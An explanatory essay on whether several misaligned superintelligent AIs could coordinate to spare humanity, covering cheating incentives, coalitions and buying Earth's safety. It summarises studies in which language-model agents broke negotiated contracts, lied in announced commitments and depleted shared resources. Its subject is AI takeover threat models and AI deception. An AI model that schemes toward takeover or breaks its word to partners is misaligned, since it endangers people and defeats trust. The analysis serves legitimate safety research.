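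But each AI could gain by cheating. If two AIs agreed to pause for a month and one secretly kept building for a single day, its industry would end up 2.3 percent larger than its rival's, and its final holdings would be about 1.2 percent larger than if it had kept the agreement. That gain is 12 million times as large as the sacrifice of an AI willing to give up a billionth of its holdings for people, so concern for humans would not stop either AI from cheating. A penalty might, if it were large enough and cheating were likely to be noticed. For example, an AI that stood to lose its gains and a tenth of its holdings if caught would keep the agreement if it thought its rival had more than about a one in ten chance of noticing.

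### How AIs could bind themselves

Tyre and others have suggested that AIs could read one another's code. An AI is a program, so a rival could in principle study it to check whether a promise is sincere, which nobody can do with a person. But the rival would have to understand a neural network, which consists of billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. It would also have to know that the program it inspected was the one running the factories, and that there were no hidden copies with other plans.

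AIs might instead limit what each of them can do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to turn the terms of an agreement into constraints on everything an agent does within a computer system, so neither side has to inspect or trust the other's agent. This could work well for payments or exchanges of data, but it would not stop an AI from building a factory outside the system. The most important promise for people, however, would be a limit on heat, which a rival could check with infrared satellites because an industry large enough to ruin the climate would be very hard to hide.

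AIs might even cooperate without communicating. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes the view that reasoners become more alike as they improve, because bad reasoners each make different mistakes. A superintelligence could then predict the others' choices from its own. If it found a good argument for betraying its partners, it would expect them to find the same argument and betray it too, leaving all of them worse off. But this depends on the AIs being very similar and on each knowing that the others are. Two AIs could reason equally well and still have different things to gain by cheating.

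The essay also describes a more thorough solution, in which the AIs build a successor together and give it everything they own. Its values would be a weighted sum of theirs. If one of ten equal AIs would give up a billionth of its resources for people and the other nine would give up nothing, the successor might give up about a tenth of a billionth. That is still several times what a month's delay would require. But the AIs would have to specify their own values exactly, which human developers cannot do for any AI today. Each AI would also have a reason to bias the successor in its own favour while building it.

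The AIs could also enforce an agreement by acting together against any AI that broke it. Millidge (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that AIs would form coalitions against any AI that threatened to dominate, much as states have done, but warns that they could fail to coordinate. To protect Earth, a coalition would have to be strong enough to punish its most powerful member.

Fast growth makes agreement harder. In the bargaining model of war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would usually prefer some way of dividing it to a war. They may still fight if one side is growing stronger, because that side cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it has more power. If two AIs started with equal industries and one industry grew 10 percent faster, it would be twice as large as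 the other by the time the slower one had doubled ten times. The slower-growing AI might prefer to attack early unless the agreement also fixed their future shares.

### Whether today's AI agents keep agreements

Researchers have used GovSim, a simulated fishery, to test how well AI agents share resources. Language models play fishers who share a lake. The remaining fish double in number after each round, up to a limit, so the group can fish forever if everyone shows restraint.

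In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, with each needing seven units of fish per round to survive. In some runs, the agents could write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under them. Rehm ran each version 40 times, using eight models. When fish were plentiful, the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5 percent of runs without laws and 75 percent with them, though the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the lake shrank until it could not feed everyone, the figures were zero without laws and 2.5 percent with them.

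Agents in the second situation could have saved the rest of the group by removing a member. They often proposed this but seldom voted for it. In a separate test of one such law, 8 percent of votes were in favour when the ballot named an agent to be removed immediately, compared with 55 percent when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Humans would be in a worse position than these agents because they would have no vote. Their deaths would also be a delayed side effect of decisions about factories, which is closer to the version of the law that more agents voted for.

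*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) found that unequal power made cooperation much harder in a similar game. Four agents shared a pool worth $120 for 12 rounds. When they had equal power, five of the six models in the main results preserved the pool in every run. When one agent was a king, who moved last and could take everything that was left, four of the six models destroyed the pool in every run.

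The kings acted against their own interests, so this result doesn't necessarily suggest that a dominant AI would be worse for people than several equal ones. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains. If the other three took $15 each, a king who did the same would earn 20 points in every round, for a total of 240. A king who took everything in the first round would earn 25 points and then nothing. These models failed because they were short-sighted, which a superintelligence may not be.

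Other experiments test whether agents keep promises. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model crossed a board of coloured squares, and each move used up a chip of the right colour. Each copy often needed the other's chips, and could promise to use its own chips for the other's later moves. The six models tested broke 32 percent of these promises on average, from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for a small Qwen model.

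When a program carried out the contracts the agents had negotiated, their joint score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's score rose by 68 percent, while the stronger player's did not change significantly. So enforcement can help the weaker side a lot without hurting the stronger one, at least when the weaker side is a party to the contract.

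More capable models also break agreements when they gain from it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol carried out 180 supply contracts with a partner that kept its side of the deal. Depending on the model and its role, they broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games. GPT-5.6-Sol did so most often, usually by refusing to make the last payment after receiving all the goods. Easier contracts did not make the models more reliable. But when they were told either not to break the contract first or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent.

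The original instructions told the models to maximise their own gain, so the results show how an agent behaves when nothing else matters to it. An AI racing for a share of the universe might be in a similar position. It would also gain most by cheating at the end of the race, when it would have little future cooperation to lose.

AIs from different developers may disagree about what counts as a promise. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three frontier models announce what they would do in six ten-round games. Some models treated the announcements as binding and others as empty talk. The trusting models fell behind in the first round and stayed behind. Agents that broke their word had usually planned to do so before making the announcement.

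### Two deadlines

Even if AIs learn to make reliable agreements, they might learn too late. Tyre thinks they would have to learn before many generations of selection remove their concern for humans, while Greenblatt thinks they would have to coordinate before industry boils the oceans. He is fairly optimistic that they would.

The growth rate of industry determines which deadline comes first. Suppose again that AIs redesign themselves every week and that each redesign has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving out concern for humans. If industry doubles every two weeks, Earth warms by 7 degrees in about four months, when 84 percent of the AI lineages that started with this concern still have it. If industry doubles every year, the same warming takes more than nine years, but by then fewer than 1 percent of those lineages still have it. Slower growth therefore gives AIs more time to save people only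 if they reach an agreement early.

In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Arnold adds that the AIs that still care must be powerful enough to impose the agreement on the rest. He worries that even a year's delay could be too long. Some AIs might still care about something but not mind whether their successors did, so they would put no resources into a coalition to preserve it. An AI with only slight concern for humans could easily have this attitude.

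AIs would have much stronger reasons than human survival to reach an early agreement, since a war could destroy much of what they wanted. One person in an online discussion guessed that such a war might consist mostly of manoeuvres and hacking, and that the loser would quickly give in and keep a smaller share of the future, perhaps without anyone destroying any property. But the AIs could agree on who owned what without protecting Earth, and they would add a rule about people only if one of them asked for it.

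### Whether the agreement would include humans

AIs that compete fiercely with one another might still divide the gains and leave humanity out. European powers fought one another for centuries, yet they divided most of Africa among themselves. No African ruler was present at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for claiming African territory. A writer who made this comparison imagined a Native American adviser who gave his people disastrously wrong advice, which was to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power among the Europeans.

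*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* explains this pattern by how easily the powerful can talk to one another. In its example, a tribe offers to help one of two rival colonial nations in return for protection. The offer is good, but the two nations meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe. Each works out what the tribe is planning, and they make each other better offers. Humans would have a further problem with superintelligences, because they could not check what an AI had really agreed to.

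The essay assumes that none of the AIs care about humans. In the first comment, a reader objected that AIs that partly share human values would form a coalition around humanity, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War, and that the other AIs would form a rival bloc. This is plausible for AIs that care enough to fight, but an AI that would give up only a billionth of its resources for people would not go to war over them. It could still bring up sparing humans in a negotiation, and humans would not need to take part themselves.

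The colonial powers also wanted Africa's land and labour, whereas Earth would be a tiny part of what the AIs were dividing. Antarctica may be a closer comparison. In 1959, during the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries agreed to reserve the continent for peaceful purposes. Antarctica's wildlife had no say in the treaty, but few governments badly wanted the land, and the treaty has lasted.

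### Buying Earth's safety

An AI that cares about people could offer the others resources to leave Earth alone. Suppose ten AIs have agreed to divide the 20 billion galaxies within reach equally, so each expects 2 billion. One of them would give up a billionth of its share for people, which is two galaxies, and the other nine would give up nothing.

To keep people alive, all ten AIs would have to wait a month, losing about a quarter of a galaxy in total, or a fortieth each. The AI that cares about people could offer each of the others slightly more than a fortieth of a galaxy to wait, which would leave them slightly better off. Including the loss from its own delay, it would give up little more than a quarter of a galaxy, far less than the two galaxies it was willing to give up.

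More generally, let *a* be the share of all resources that belongs to the AI that cares. As before, *k* is the share of its own resources that it would give up for people, and *c* is the share that everyone loses by sparing them. It can afford to compensate the others if

*a* × *k* > *c*.

For a dominant AI, *a* is 1, so this becomes the original condition, *k* > *c*. The table shows what AIs of different sizes could do if each were willing to give up a billionth of its own resources.

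| Share of all resources | Galaxies it would give up | Can it pay for a month's delay (a quarter of a galaxy)? | Can it pay for a year's delay (about three galaxies)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| A half | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| A tenth | 2 | Yes | No |
| A hundredth | 0.2 | No | No |

Christiano guesses in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that the ten AIs together would gain between a fiftieth of a galaxy and 20 galaxies by killing humans. The AI that cares about humans could easily give up the lower amount to spare them, but not the higher one.

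The buyer might also have to give the others more than they would lose. Any one of the nine could make Earth unlivable, so each could refuse to wait unless it got a better offer. The buyer could offer each of them almost nine times what it lost, but if they all demanded ten times their losses, there would be no deal. An AI could even invent plans for Earth just to get compensation. The others would also need to trust the buyer, because they would wait now and collect their galaxies much later, which brings back the problem of binding agreements.

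### More AIs, more chances

With a single AI in charge, everything depends on whether that one cares about people. With several, it may be enough if any of them does. If there are ten AIs and each independently has a 10 percent chance of caring, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

If an agreement then lets that AI protect Earth, people could be safer with ten AIs than with one. Suppose that a dominant AI would also have a 10 percent chance of caring and would always spare people if it did. Having ten AIs would be better for people as long as the chance of a workable agreement was above

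0.10 / 0.65 ≈ 15 percent.

But the ten AIs are unlikely to be independent. Developers train them on much the same human writing with similar methods, and Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar preferences. Many of the AIs might also be copies of one another. If all ten were copies of just two models, the chance that at least one cared would be only 19 percent, and people would be better off with ten AIs only if an agreement were more likely than not. If all ten were copies of one model, having ten would not improve people's chances.

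More AIs also mean more chances that one of them wants people dead. If the chance is 1 percent for each of ten independent AIs, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 percent. That AI's preference might be as slight as another AI's concern for people, in which case the AI that cared could offer more for their survival than the hostile AI would offer for their deaths. If the preference was strong, the other AIs would have to restrain the hostile AI by force.

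An AI that cares about people can therefore save them only if it can stop the other AIs or get them to accept something in exchange for sparing people. It could do neither in an all-out race with no means of making reliable agreements. Unless it could build shelters, it would then help people no more than an AI with no concern for them.

### Legal rights for AIs

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed an agreement that does not require AIs to care about people. They argue that humans and misaligned AIs are by default in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is better off disabling the other. A law against harming AIs needlessly would do little to change this. But if AIs could own property, make contracts and sue, both sides could gain from many small trades over a long period, and neither would want to lose those gains by starting a war.

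For example, an AI that wants to find prime numbers might never have enough chips. Even if it could do any job better than a person, it might prefer to pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip to look for primes. It could pay them with something easy for it to make, such as a new vaccine.

In an online discussion of the proposal, a commenter objected that AIs could soon own everything. Unlike a country's workforce, AIs can copy themselves whenever there is a job to do, so people might not keep an advantage at anything for long. An AI would also need to respect human property only until it was strong enough to take it. The commenter suggested giving rights to the first AIs but not to an unlimited number of copies.

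The proposal could work better with several AIs. As another commenter pointed out, an AI that helped destroy humanity would be left with partners that had just shown how ruthless they were. Each AI might prefer to keep a legal system that protected its property from the others, and human property could survive under it. But the AIs could also keep the laws that protected them and drop those that protected people, just as colonial powers honoured treaties with one another while breaking those with the people whose land they took. Legal rights for AIs would therefore protect people best before a takeover, while people still had something to sell and courts that could enforce a contract.
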